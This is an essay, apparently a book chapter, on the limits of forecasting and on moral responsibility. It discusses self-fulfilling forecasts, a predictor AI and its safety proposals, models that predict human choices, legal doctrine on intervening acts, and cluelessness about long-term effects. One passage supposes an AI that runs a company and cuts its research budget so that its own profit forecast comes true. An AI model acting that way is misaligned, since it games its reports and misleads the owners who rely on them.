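Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this kind of reaction in experiments with 1,305 people. In the basic game, participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Box A contained $1. Participants heard that an AI had predicted their choice and that Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In the first experiment, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% when they heard that a random wheel had determined its contents. In the second, the figures were 42–45% and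 15%.

No AI had predicted anything, so the participants were reacting only to the idea of a prediction. Supposed predictions by human experts also had this effect. In written scenarios based on the same problem, people gave up the guaranteed benefit in 27% of cases when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction. Each supposed prediction affected what people stood to gain, so they had more reason to think about it than about most forecasts.

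In a further experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The supposed AI always predicted that some of them would take only Box B and that the others would take both boxes. The accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, because more of the people predicted to take both boxes did so as the game went on. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but these participants may simply have learned from their results. Box B was always empty for them, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had good reason to stop.

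### Predicting oneself

A forecaster can't hide a forecast from itself. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*, Wolpert reviews his proof that no physical computer can correctly answer every question it could be asked about the physical world. His very broad definition of a computer covers anything that has an input and whose output pairs a question with an answer.

The core of the argument is to ask the computer whether its answer to this very question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because it has denied giving the answer it just gave. Wolpert's results hold even for infinitely fast computers and do not depend on chaos or quantum physics.

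Wolpert also proves that no computer can be guaranteed to correctly predict every system outside itself before the event. Suppose one computer is programmed to predict what a second will print, while the second is programmed to predict the first one's answer and print the opposite. If both predictions were correct, the two outputs would have to be the same and different at once, so at least one of the computers must fail.

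These proofs rule out a computer that is right about everything, but not one that is right about almost everything. They rely on a question built so that the computer cannot answer it correctly. Most questions about a computer's later behaviour are not like this, and it can answer many of them easily, such as what it will print if someone asks it for two plus two.

An AI faces a more practical difficulty in forecasting outcomes that depend on its own later decisions. Suppose an AI runs a company and the owners ask it to forecast next year's profits, which depend on decisions it hasn't made yet. To know what it would decide after a month of analysis, it may have to do the analysis, which would mean making the decision early. Other decisions will depend on events it can't foresee.

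The forecast may also influence the AI's decisions. After predicting profits of $10 million, the AI could cut the research budget in December to reach that figure. Its forecast would look accurate, but the accuracy would come from its control of the company, as with the manager of the fish pond.

Conditional forecasts work here too. The AI can tell the owners what profits to expect if it expands abroad and if it doesn't, without predicting which it will do. It needs these forecasts anyway to choose sensibly. They still require some assumption about its later decisions, so it may have to forecast the results of a whole policy, such as expanding abroad and withdrawing if sales stay below a stated level.

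### Forecasting a world in which nobody reads the forecast

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that predict but never act. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues call their version a "Scientist AI". Self-altering forecasts complicate this plan, because a system that can choose among several self-fulfilling answers can influence the world just by answering questions.

Heitzig describes one proposed solution, which is to ask how likely an event would be if someone deleted the answer before anyone read it. In that imagined world the answer has no effect, so the forecaster has nothing to gain by choosing one answer over another and no longer has to find a fixed point.

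The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if no one had seen it. In Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success without any forecast is 40%. If the AI reports 40%, this discourages the founder and her investors, and the chance falls to 31%. In the election example, the pollster would announce 58% and the candidate would get 55.6%. In the Covid example, the forecaster would announce that an outbreak was certain, and the officials would then prevent it.

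How much this matters depends on what the reader needs. The Covid forecast is useful to the officials because it shows what will happen if they do nothing. It would mislead a hospital manager who wanted to know how many beds to prepare. If millions of people consult an AI every day, a world in which nobody read its forecasts for ten years might also be very different from the real one.

The wording of the question also matters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that users can tell a predictive model to assume an observation, but not a fact about the world. The model then infers whatever would best explain the observation. In the paper's example, a model that learns a particular researcher has left the San Francisco area might infer that there has been an earthquake. Similarly, a model told to assume that nobody read its forecast about a startup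 might infer that the company had already closed. The question should therefore ask for a causal forecast of what would happen if someone deleted the answer and everything else stayed the same.

The proposal also depends on the system trying only to answer the question it is asked. Hubinger and colleagues assume a predictor that makes each prediction as good as it can and does not choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. They treat whether training would produce such a system as a separate question.

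Heitzig prefers to let people read the forecast and to remove the AI's choice by requiring it to report the smallest range that meets his conditions. If people adopted any number or narrower range within the reported range, the resulting chance would still lie inside it. The range for the startup runs from 10% to 40% if people react no more extremely to a range than to the numbers in it. The startup's chance is 40% without any forecast, and the AI would eventually reach 10% if it started from 40% and kept correcting its forecast, first to 31% and then to 23%.

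This moves the choice from the AI to whoever writes the rule. Another of Heitzig's rules gives a range that includes every self-fulfilling answer. Here that range is 10% to 90%, from which the founder learns almost nothing. The range of 10% to 40% is more informative, but announcing it leaves her with a poor chance of success, while announcing 90% would have made her very likely to succeed.

### A weaker limit than Morgenstern's

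Morgenstern was right that publishing a forecast can make it false, but wrong that it always must. A forecaster that knows how people will react can often publish a forecast that stays true after they do. When it can't, it can usually make a secret or conditional forecast instead. The equation R(P) = P contains no lead time, so self-alteration doesn't set the kind of horizon that chaos does. R is harder to know for forecasts about the distant future, because people have longer to react to them and to one another's reactions, but a better forecaster could narrow this gap in knowledge.

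A more trusted forecaster also has more influence over what happens. If only one forecast would come true once announced, the forecaster can announce that one. If several would, the evidence does not determine which to announce, and the forecaster's choice affects what happens. Staying silent also has an effect, since in the startup example it leaves the founder with a 40% chance.

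## Free choices between an act and its effects

Many actions affect others only through a choice that someone else makes later. For example, a chemistry teacher might explain how explosives work, and years later a former pupil might become a mining engineer or a bomber.

People who say that free choice limits foresight or responsibility often treat two claims as one. The first is that nobody can foresee a free choice. The second is that a free choice relieves earlier agents of responsibility even when they foresaw it. Either could be true without the other. If a teacher had known that a pupil would make a bomb, it would still be unclear whether the bombing was partly the teacher's fault. If the teacher had no way of knowing, ignorance would already be an excuse, without any appeal to the pupil's freedom.

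### What freedom implies for prediction

How predictable a free choice can be depends on what freedom is, and philosophers disagree about that. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) sorts the main positions by how they answer an argument by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, the state of the world in the age of the dinosaurs fixed what everyone chooses today. Nobody can alter that past state, so under determinism nobody can alter today's choices and nobody has free will.

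Hard determinists accept this conclusion. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, think people are free and that determinism is therefore false. Compatibilists think the conclusion doesn't follow, because people choose freely when they weigh their options and act on their own reasons, even if earlier events caused those reasons.

If libertarians about free will are right, nothing settles a free choice in advance, and a forecaster can know at most its probability. But that probability can be very high, which leaves room for calibrated forecasts with a lot of skill. A landlord whose tenant has paid the rent on time for 200 months can forecast the next payment with great confidence, even if the tenant could still decide not to pay.

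If compatibilists are right, a free choice may be as predictable as anything else. Someone who leaves a wallet at a friend's house expects to get it back with the money still inside, because the friend is honest. Few people would call the friend less free than an acquaintance who might keep the money.

Aaronson takes a stricter view of freedom. He accepts that impersonal laws govern everything, but he finds it hard to see why anyone would call a person free if a machine could actually predict all her choices, or give exact probabilities for them. Randomness with known odds isn't enough for freedom, since a radioactive atom decays that way and nobody thinks it is free.

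He argues that freedom needs *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty that nobody can reliably express as a probability. For example, people don't agree on the probability of contact with an alien civilisation in the next 500 years, whereas almost everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now.

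Aaronson acknowledges that many people reject his condition. They would call an action free even if a computer in another room had predicted it days earlier, as long as the person made the choice herself. Of these positions, only Aaronson's implies that even probabilistic forecasts of a free person's choices must fail.

### Whether one mind could predict another

Aaronson argues that even if predicting a person takes as much computation as the person uses to decide, this is an obstacle only to predicting oneself. To predict Bob, Alice needs only a little more computing power than he has. Aaronson compares this to the result in computer science that a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the length of the input. Alice can also keep her forecast secret from Bob, who might defy it if he heard it.

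Alice's computer would also have to run faster than Bob's brain to finish before he does, an engineering problem that a superhuman AI might well solve. It would be harder to learn the state of Bob's brain in the great detail she would need, and if Heninger and Johnson are right about chaos in the brain, her copy would soon stop matching his brain.

Even with a perfect copy of Bob, Alice could learn only what he would do in a given situation. To know what he will do next month, she would also have to know what will happen to him before then, which may depend on the weather, the news and what other people say to him. So she could make accurate conditional forecasts about Bob long before she could forecast his life.

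### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Engineers might one day overcome any practical obstacle to scanning a brain, perhaps with microscopic robots, so Aaronson looks for an obstacle in the laws of physics. His best candidate is the *no-cloning theorem*. According to this theorem, no physical procedure can copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring the state reveals only part of the information in it and destroys the rest.

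Quantum randomness alone would not give him what he wants, because a forecaster who knew the state could calculate the exact odds of each outcome. He needs states that nobody could ever have learned. He suggests that some might go back to the Big Bang, since the laws of physics describe how the universe changes but do not fix how it started. He calls particles in such states "freebits". For a freebit to make a choice unpredictable, three things would have to happen:

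1. The particle travels from the early universe without its state depending on any large object, such as a star or a laser, that a forecaster could have measured to work out the odds.
2. It reaches someone's brain and disturbs it slightly, for example by causing a channel in the wall of one neuron to open.
3. Chaotic activity in the brain amplifies the disturbance until it changes a decision.

Aaronson doesn't claim to know whether this ever happens, which is a question for physics and neuroscience. The faint radiation left over from the early universe could supply some of the particles. But hot gas released that radiation about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and the gas might count as a large object of the kind that step 1 excludes. The radiation also doesn't reach people deep in a mine, who presumably are as free there as they are above ground.

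Aaronson takes another objection more seriously. An AI on an ordinary computer could settle close decisions by watching a gerbil run around in a box. If the gerbil were unpredictable in the required way, the AI would be free while connected to it and would stop being free when disconnected. That seems absurd, and unpredictable noise in a brain might be no more relevant to freedom than the gerbil is. He answers that people can disconnect the gerbil without changing the AI's program, whereas the brain's noise may be inseparable from its thinking. He remains sceptical of the whole picture and presents it as an idea that evidence could refute.

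Even if freebits exist, they would make few choices unpredictable. Aaronson accepts that people are mostly predictable, and imagines a machine that predicts what they will order for dinner and which socks they will wear but regularly fails to predict the decisions that change their lives. That would be an important limit, because those decisions tend to have the largest effects. But these decisions would be hard to predict even without freebits, because each person makes too few of them to provide much earlier behaviour to learn from.

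### How well models predict individual choices

Nobody has built anything close to that machine. In one experiment that Aaronson describes, neuroscientists used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60% of the time. He had once written a simple program that did better without scans. People pressed two keys in any order they liked, and the program used patterns in their earlier presses to guess the next key correctly about 70% of the time.

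Newer systems also learn from past behaviour, but on a much larger scale. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on people whose choices it had not seen in training. Given what a person had done so far in an experiment, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the person's actual next choice, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the same language model without the extra training. These figures are geometric means, which fall sharply if a model gives a very low probability to something that happens.

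Researchers dispute whether this makes Centaur a good theory of the human mind, though a forecaster needs only its predictions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating Centaur as such a theory, but accepts that it seems to predict some participants' decisions effectively.

Centaur is given a person's earlier choices in the same task, but a forecaster more often has to predict what someone will do in a new kind of situation. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 591 people who each did several tasks. In one test, the paper's model used a person's behaviour in one kind of task, such as sharing money, to predict their choices in another, such as gambling. Knowing how someone behaved in one setting helped only a little. When the choices to predict involved risk or delay, the model typically gave a 49% probability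 to the choice the person made, compared with 45% for a version of Centaur and 48% for an ordinary language model with no training on human choices.

Detailed knowledge of a person helps more when the question is about opinions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, and two weeks later they answered the same questions again. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives what a person said and has to predict that person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

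| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this work became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was 85% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, not 85% of all answers. Scoring this way can make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. In the current results, the interview and survey together score 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

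How often people repeat their own earlier answers is a useful comparison for a forecaster's accuracy, but a better system might exceed it. Suppose someone's answer to a question depends on her mood, and she would say "yes" 88% of the time. Two of her answers would match only 79% of the time, because either could be the unusual one. A forecaster who always predicted "yes" would be right 88% of the time.

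The simulations did much worse when money was at stake. Park and colleagues also had the participants play five economic games, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations that used the interview and surveys were wrong by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated people tended to do what would earn them the most, but the real ones often didn't. Participants' choices had a correlation of 0.90 with their own choices two weeks later, but only 0.45 to 0.50 with the choices of simulations that used surveys or interviews. The simulations missed much of this consistency, so a better forecaster could have predicted more.

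These experiments show little about how far ahead anyone can predict a choice. The information about a person was at most about two weeks older than the answer it was used to predict, and most of the choices had no lasting consequences. Attempts to predict what happens in people's lives over longer periods have had much weaker results, partly because so much else happens in between.

### When groups are predictable and when one person decides

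*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called Chiron on both individuals and groups. Chiron predicted individual responses, mostly questionnaire answers, with an average accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 39–42% for leading general-purpose models. It also simulated 15 social science experiments that it had not trained on. When researchers in those experiments treated two groups differently and compared them, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of the effect 90.5% of the time.

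*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a similar result for opinion surveys. Without any interviews, an AI model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic facts. The contrast with individual prediction arises partly because a direction has only two possibilities, while a questionnaire item often has more.

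The rest comes from averaging. If n people each make a choice independently with probability p, the share who make it will typically differ from p by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If each of a shop's customers has a 30% chance of buying something, nobody can say whether the next one will. But among 10,000 customers, the share who buy will typically be within half a percentage point of 30%. The shopkeeper can predict this without knowing anything about any particular customer, even if they all choose freely.

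Averaging works only if the customers don't all respond to the same thing. An advertisement might be equally likely to succeed, giving each customer a 50% chance of buying, or to fail, giving each a 10% chance. The forecast for a single customer is then 30%, but the final share of buyers will be near 50% or near 10%, however many customers there are. The same happens when people copy one another, as they did in the Music Lab experiment.

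An outcome can also be uncertain even when the share of people making each choice is predictable. If a million voters each toss a fair coin to choose between two candidates, the winner's share will almost certainly be within a quarter of a percentage point of 50%, but no one can predict who will win.

When one person's choice decides the outcome, a forecaster cannot average over many people's choices. A forecast of whether a president will order an attack is no better than the forecaster's knowledge of that president and the situation.

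An outcome is harder to foresee if it needs several people to choose in a particular way. If a harm will happen only if ten people in turn each do something that is 90% likely, its chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. But if any one of ten people could cause the harm and each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 65%. An agent may therefore foresee that somebody will misuse what it provides, without knowing who, but not where a long chain of individual decisions will lead.

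### The intervening act

An *intervening act* is a voluntary act by another person that comes between someone's conduct and a harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré illustrated its usual effect in *Causation in the Law* (1959) with a man who throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken. He has caused a forest fire if an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest. But if the flames are about to go out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger, rather than the man, has caused the fire.

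Hart and Honoré hold that a later act usually cuts off the earlier person's causal responsibility if it is free, informed and deliberate. The act of a small child, or of someone under threat, usually doesn't. The principle depends on the kind of act that came later, so it can apply even when the earlier person foresaw that act.

The most important exception covers cases where the risk of the later act is what made the earlier conduct wrong. A security guard who falls asleep can't excuse himself on the grounds that the burglars chose freely to break in. His job was to prevent break-ins, and he would have no such duty if the burglars' choice always excused him.

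The best-known English example is the House of Lords case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962 three officers took a group of young offenders from a borstal, a kind of youth prison, to an island in Poole Harbour, then went to bed and left them unsupervised. Seven of the offenders escaped in a yacht and crashed it into another, whose owners sued the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the officers. The judges had to assume the owners' account was true and decide whether the ministry could be liable at all.

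According to *Dorset Yacht Company Ltd v Home Office*, the Court of Appeal's judgment in the same case, lawyers in earlier times would have dismissed such a claim on the ground that the prisoner's own act broke the chain of causation. The House of Lords allowed the claim to go ahead. Lord Reid, one of the judges in the majority, reasoned that the officers would be answering for their own carelessness rather than for what the young men did, since they knew or should have known that such carelessness would probably lead to this kind of damage. All seven young men had criminal records, five had escaped before, and the harbour was full of boats.

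Lord Reid also proposed a general test, under which a human act that comes between the carelessness and the damage counts as a new cause unless it was "something very likely to happen". It is not enough that the act was foreseeable. He compared this to a lottery, where a ticket buyer can foresee that he may win, but nobody would call winning the probable result of buying a ticket.

One of his precedents was a Scottish case from 1889. A promoter advertised that a balloon would land at a recreation ground, but it landed in a nearby field, and the crowd rushed in and ruined the crops. Each person in the crowd chose to run into the field, but the judges thought nothing else could be expected. They let the farmers' claim against the promoter proceed.

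Lord Reid treated human acts differently from physical events. When only physical events lie between the carelessness and the damage, he said, people can look back and see that the damage was inevitable. They can't say this when one of the links is a human choice, because in practice nobody accepts that everything is predetermined. But people can foresee a choice that isn't inevitable, and his own test requires only that the choice was very likely.

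Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, objected that Lord Reid had replaced foreseeability with likelihood on the basis of only two cases. The Court of Appeal considered Lord Reid's test in *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981). A council's workmen had broken a water main and damaged a house, which then stood empty. Squatters moved in and did damage that cost nearly £30,000 to repair. The first judge cited Lord Reid and held that the council did not have to pay for the squatters' damage. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result, but its judges gave different reasons and did not settle how likely a later act has to be.

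The moral case for the intervening-act principle is partly about fairness. The person who acts last usually has the most control over whether the harm happens. And if people were responsible for whatever others did next, a criminal could make an innocent person responsible for a murder by threatening to commit it unless she obeyed.

But one person's blame for a harm does not reduce anyone else's. Two people who plan a robbery together are not each half as guilty as someone who plans one alone. So even if a bomber is fully to blame for a bombing, that doesn't settle how much blame belongs to someone who knowingly sold him the explosives. The principle may be a reason to blame the seller less than the bomber, but it is less convincing as a reason not to blame the seller at all.

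### Anthropic's rule for Claude

The AI company Anthropic has included a rule of this weaker kind in *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. On the document's official page, Anthropic calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. Anthropic uses the text in training but warns that the model may not always live up to it.

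In a version of the text on an unofficial site, Anthropic treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that occur through "the free actions of a third party". In the same passage, Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone has asked it to do. The passage compares Claude to a building contractor who gives clients what they want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

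Hart and Honoré's principle is about who caused the harm, while Anthropic's rule is about how bad it would be for Claude to contribute to it. On their view, an intervening act usually ends causal responsibility, but under Anthropic's rule it only makes the harm count for less. The passage doesn't specify how much less, and the word "generally" allows exceptions. If Claude could foresee that a user would very probably hurt someone with its help, the user's freedom would not be enough to make helping acceptable.

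### A seller who is 5% or 95% sure

Suppose a customer wants to buy a strong acid, and the seller thinks there is a 5% chance that the customer will attack someone with it. In a second case, the seller has overheard him making threats and puts the chance at 95%. In both cases, the customer freely chooses whether to attack.

If the seller's probabilities are calibrated, 19 out of 20 customers to whom she gives a 95% chance of attacking someone will do so. Libertarians and compatibilists can both accept that she could know this. Libertarians would add that each of those customers could still change his mind, but the 95% figure already accounts for that possibility.

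Whether his freedom relieves her of responsibility depends on the rule:

- **Hart and Honoré's principle.** The attack is deliberate, so the customer is normally its cause whether the chance was 5% or 95%. The exception applies if the risk of an attack is what makes the sale wrong. If the law requires sellers to check a buyer's licence for exactly this reason, a seller who skips the check may share responsibility even at 5%.
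- **Lord Reid's test.** At 5%, the attack is only a foreseeable possibility and counts as a new cause. At 95%, it is very likely, so the customer's choice does not break the chain. The victim would still have to show that the seller owed a duty of care, which was easier to argue against officers who had the offenders in their custody.
- **Anthropic's rule.** The harm counts for less than if the seller had thrown the acid herself, but it counts in both versions. If passing through someone else's choice halved its weight, selling at 95% would be as bad as doing something that had a 47.5% chance of causing the injury directly.

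Selling would be careless even at a 5% chance of an attack, because the harm is so serious. The American negligence calculation compares the expected loss with the cost of preventing it. A 5% chance of an injury worth $1 million gives an expected loss of $50,000, while refusing the sale might cost the seller $20 in profit. Under Lord Reid's test, however, a probability this low might break the legal chain between the sale and the injury, so that she would not have to pay for the attack.

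It also matters what would happen if she refused. One formal measure of blameworthiness described earlier is the chance of harm given what the agent did minus the chance given the alternative. If the customer can't get acid anywhere else, the result is 0.05 in the first version and 0.95 in the second. If he has an 80% chance of getting it from another shop and would be just as likely to use it, refusing removes only a fifth of the risk, and the figures fall to 0.01 and 0.19. The measure doesn't account for the harm depending on his free choice. Someone who accepts Anthropic's rule would want to reduce the figures further, while someone who thinks a seller should never knowingly arm an attacker would say the other shop doesn't excuse the sale.

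Better forecasting would change a seller's choices. Suppose that five in every 100 customers will misuse the acid. A seller who can't tell them apart gives each customer a 5% chance of misusing it, so no single sale meets Lord Reid's test. A much better judge of people might give five customers a 95% chance each and the other 95 about 0.26% each. She could refuse the five and serve everyone else, though about one in 20 of the people she turned away would have done nothing wrong. If she sold to the five anyway, she could no longer call the attacks mere possibilities, even though the customers would be just as free as before.

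## Whether limited foresight limits responsibility

A seller who can judge her customers better bears more responsibility. The argument from limited foresight relies on the same link between ability and responsibility. It concludes that no one bears much responsibility, because no one, however intelligent, can see far ahead.

Moral philosophers have known for more than a century that an act's effects may go on forever and that people can foresee only the earliest ones. They mostly worried about how anyone could then know that any act is right, not about whether limited foresight limits responsibility.

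### Ripples on a pond

Moore (1903) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*. To know which of two acts is better, we would have to compare their effects over the whole future. In practice, nobody relies on forecasts beyond a few centuries, and people usually think they have acted rationally if they have done more good than harm over a few years, months or days. They assume that later effects won't usually reverse the balance.

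Moore thought that without some proof of this assumption, nobody had rational grounds for calling any act even probably right. He tentatively suggested that an act's effects spread out over time until they are too slight to matter, so in most cases "it will be all the same a hundred years hence".

In 1973 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared an act's remote effects to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped into a pond, which soon shrink to almost nothing. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, quotes Smart's reason for wanting this to be true. Smart thought that if remote effects didn't fade, they would be a problem for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, and also for any moral theory that includes a duty to help others.

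If Smart were right, limited foresight would hardly matter, because our acts would have few effects past the horizon for anyone to be responsible for. But James Lenman argued in 2000 that many effects grow instead of dying away. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's example of Richard, a bandit in southern Germany about 2,100 years ago. Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, Richard's decision to spare her led to the harm Hitler did to millions of people.

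Richard's choice affected who was born later, and each of those people affected who was born after them. Much smaller acts can do the same. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) imagines stopping on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does is partly a result of the help.

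Greaves shows that the good and bad effects probably would not cancel out over time. Suppose that helping the woman does one unit of good and leads to 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. The typical size of their net total grows with the square root of the number of effects, and here it is about 80 units. The later effects therefore matter far more than the help itself, and the chance that helping turns out better than walking past is only 50.4%.

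### Unknown effects that balance

Nobody can know whether helping the old woman or walking past will turn out better. But people can still choose by *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Greaves concludes that such effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, which is therefore just the one unit of good from helping.

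Philosophers use the term *cluelessness* for having no basis for judging which of two acts will have the better overall consequences. Greaves calls balanced cases like this one "simple" cluelessness and thinks they pose no real problem for making decisions.

In an example from Norcross, a dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner called Smith lives or dies. The dictator's staff toss a coin, which the visitor can't see. If it lands heads, a second prisoner, Jones, will share Smith's fate, and if tails, Jones will get the opposite. Choosing life for Smith saves 1.5 lives on average, and choosing death saves 0.5. Norcross thinks the choice is just as clear if the lives of seven million other prisoners also depend on it in unknown ways.

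This kind of case best supports the argument from limited foresight. Jones has a 50% chance of dying whatever the visitor decides. The formal measure of blameworthiness compares the chance of harm under each option, so it is zero for his death. The visitor has no reason to choose differently for Jones's sake, and nobody could fairly blame the visitor if Jones died.

This excuse depends on how much the agent could find out, so a visitor who could see the coins would lose it. Suppose each of the seven million prisoners has a separate coin. One choice would then typically save about 2,100 more people than the other, and a visitor who knew which it was would have a strong reason to make it.

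For many effects, no forecaster could see the equivalent of the coins. If an act affects someone's life 80 years later only through the weather and a long series of chance meetings, even a superhuman AI could not tell whether the act would help or harm that person. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would be responsible for almost everything. A real AI could not steer history with a single remark, as the AI in the story does, because it would not know which remark to make.

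Lenman objected that having no evidence either way does not justify assigning equal probabilities. A rule of always assigning them in such cases leads to contradictions. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf. If the options are "red" and "not red", the rule gives a 50% probability that the book is red, but if they are red, blue, yellow and so on, the probability of red is much lower. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted rule fails, and that doctors and scientists could hardly do without some version of it.

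People often have a better reason than ignorance for assigning equal probabilities to chaotic effects. Shiller points out that putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle does not change the chance of drawing it afterwards. People know this because they know what shuffling does. Chaos mixes many physical systems in a similar way.

### Reasons on both sides

Other cases lack this balance. Greaves calls our cluelessness "complex" when we have some reasons to think one act's later effects would be much better than another's, other reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

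Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Evaluators estimate how many young children's lives the nets save, and on that basis rank the charity among the best. But saving children also affects population size, because the children may have children of their own and parents may have fewer children when fewer die. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Another concern is that foreign-funded health services might make governments less likely to provide their own. These arguments are too different from one another to cancel out as the stories about the dictator do.

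One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a health programme will certainly save 100 lives, and decades later its side effects will either save another 1,000 people or kill 1,000. If the evidence supports any probability from 40% to 60% that the side effects will save lives, the expected result ranges from 100 lives lost to 300 saved.

Greaves compares three rules for such cases. A liberal rule allows an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so the agent may either fund the programme or not. A restrictive rule forbids an act if an alternative is better at any probability in the range, so both choices are wrong. Under the third rule, there is no definite answer about whether either choice is permissible. Greaves finds the third the most promising account of why such decisions feel uncomfortable. But she notes that choosing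 a job or a university course has the same structure, and that most people do so without much anguish.

No amount of intelligence would remove simple cluelessness about chaotic effects, but more intelligence could reduce complex cluelessness. If better research on birth rates and health policy raised the lowest reasonable probability from 40% to 46%, the programme would save at least 20 lives on average. An AI that could do this research would have less excuse for refusing to fund the programme.

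*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If it is right, the unknown effects of everyday acts may be harder to set aside, which would make it harder to know what to do. But this would not show that the agent was to blame for those effects.

### How an act's influence fades

Shiller defends a version of the ripples idea compatible with Lenman's example. Sparing Angie may have completely changed which people lived in the 20th century while hardly changing the chance that one of them would be a genocidal dictator. Over time, an act can change more and more of what actually happens even as its effect on the chances shrinks.

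He illustrates this with two biased coins. One lands heads 98% of the time and the other lands tails 98% of the time. Someone picks a coin and keeps tossing it until it lands against its bias, then switches to the other coin, and so on. The choice of starting coin affects later tosses less and less:

| Toss | Chance of heads, starting with the heads coin | Chance of heads, starting with the tails coin |
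|---|---|---|
| 1st | 98% | 2% |
| 10th | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 50th | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| 100th | 50.8% | 49.2% |

Shiller thinks most everyday acts work like this, because so many later events could undo any bias they introduce. He assumes that some events are truly random, but for questions of responsibility, it is enough that no forecaster could predict them. He accepts that some special acts have lasting effects, and the coin example shows why. If each coin landed against its bias only once in a million tosses, the choice of starting coin would still almost determine the 100th toss.

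Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, built this kind of fading into a model of very long-term effects. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how it might affect the far future, which for Tarsney begins in 1,000 years. He compared spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected value of the second option is

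EV = p ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the spending raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The value per year of civilisation existing is v(t), and the integral adds this up from then until the universe or the Earth can no longer support life. The rate r is how many events per year would wipe out the difference the spending made, such as a later catastrophe that destroyed civilisation anyway. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t. The coins follow the same pattern, with r equal to about 0.041 per toss.

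If people stay on Earth and v is constant, the expected value is roughly pv/r. With Tarsney's deliberately pessimistic figures, including a p of two in 100 trillion, preventing extinction then beats public health only if r is below about one such event in 83 million years. If people settle other stars, v grows roughly with the cube of time, and r only has to be below about one event in 7,400 years.

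The results depend heavily on the inputs. If p were one in 10 billion and civilisation on Earth were 100 times as valuable each year, r could be as high as 0.006 even if people never settled other stars. Tarsney also allowed for uncertainty about r, whether people will settle other stars, how fast they would spread and how much value each star would support. Extinction prevention then came out far ahead. But much of its advantage may come from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and he is uneasy about deciding the matter on that basis.

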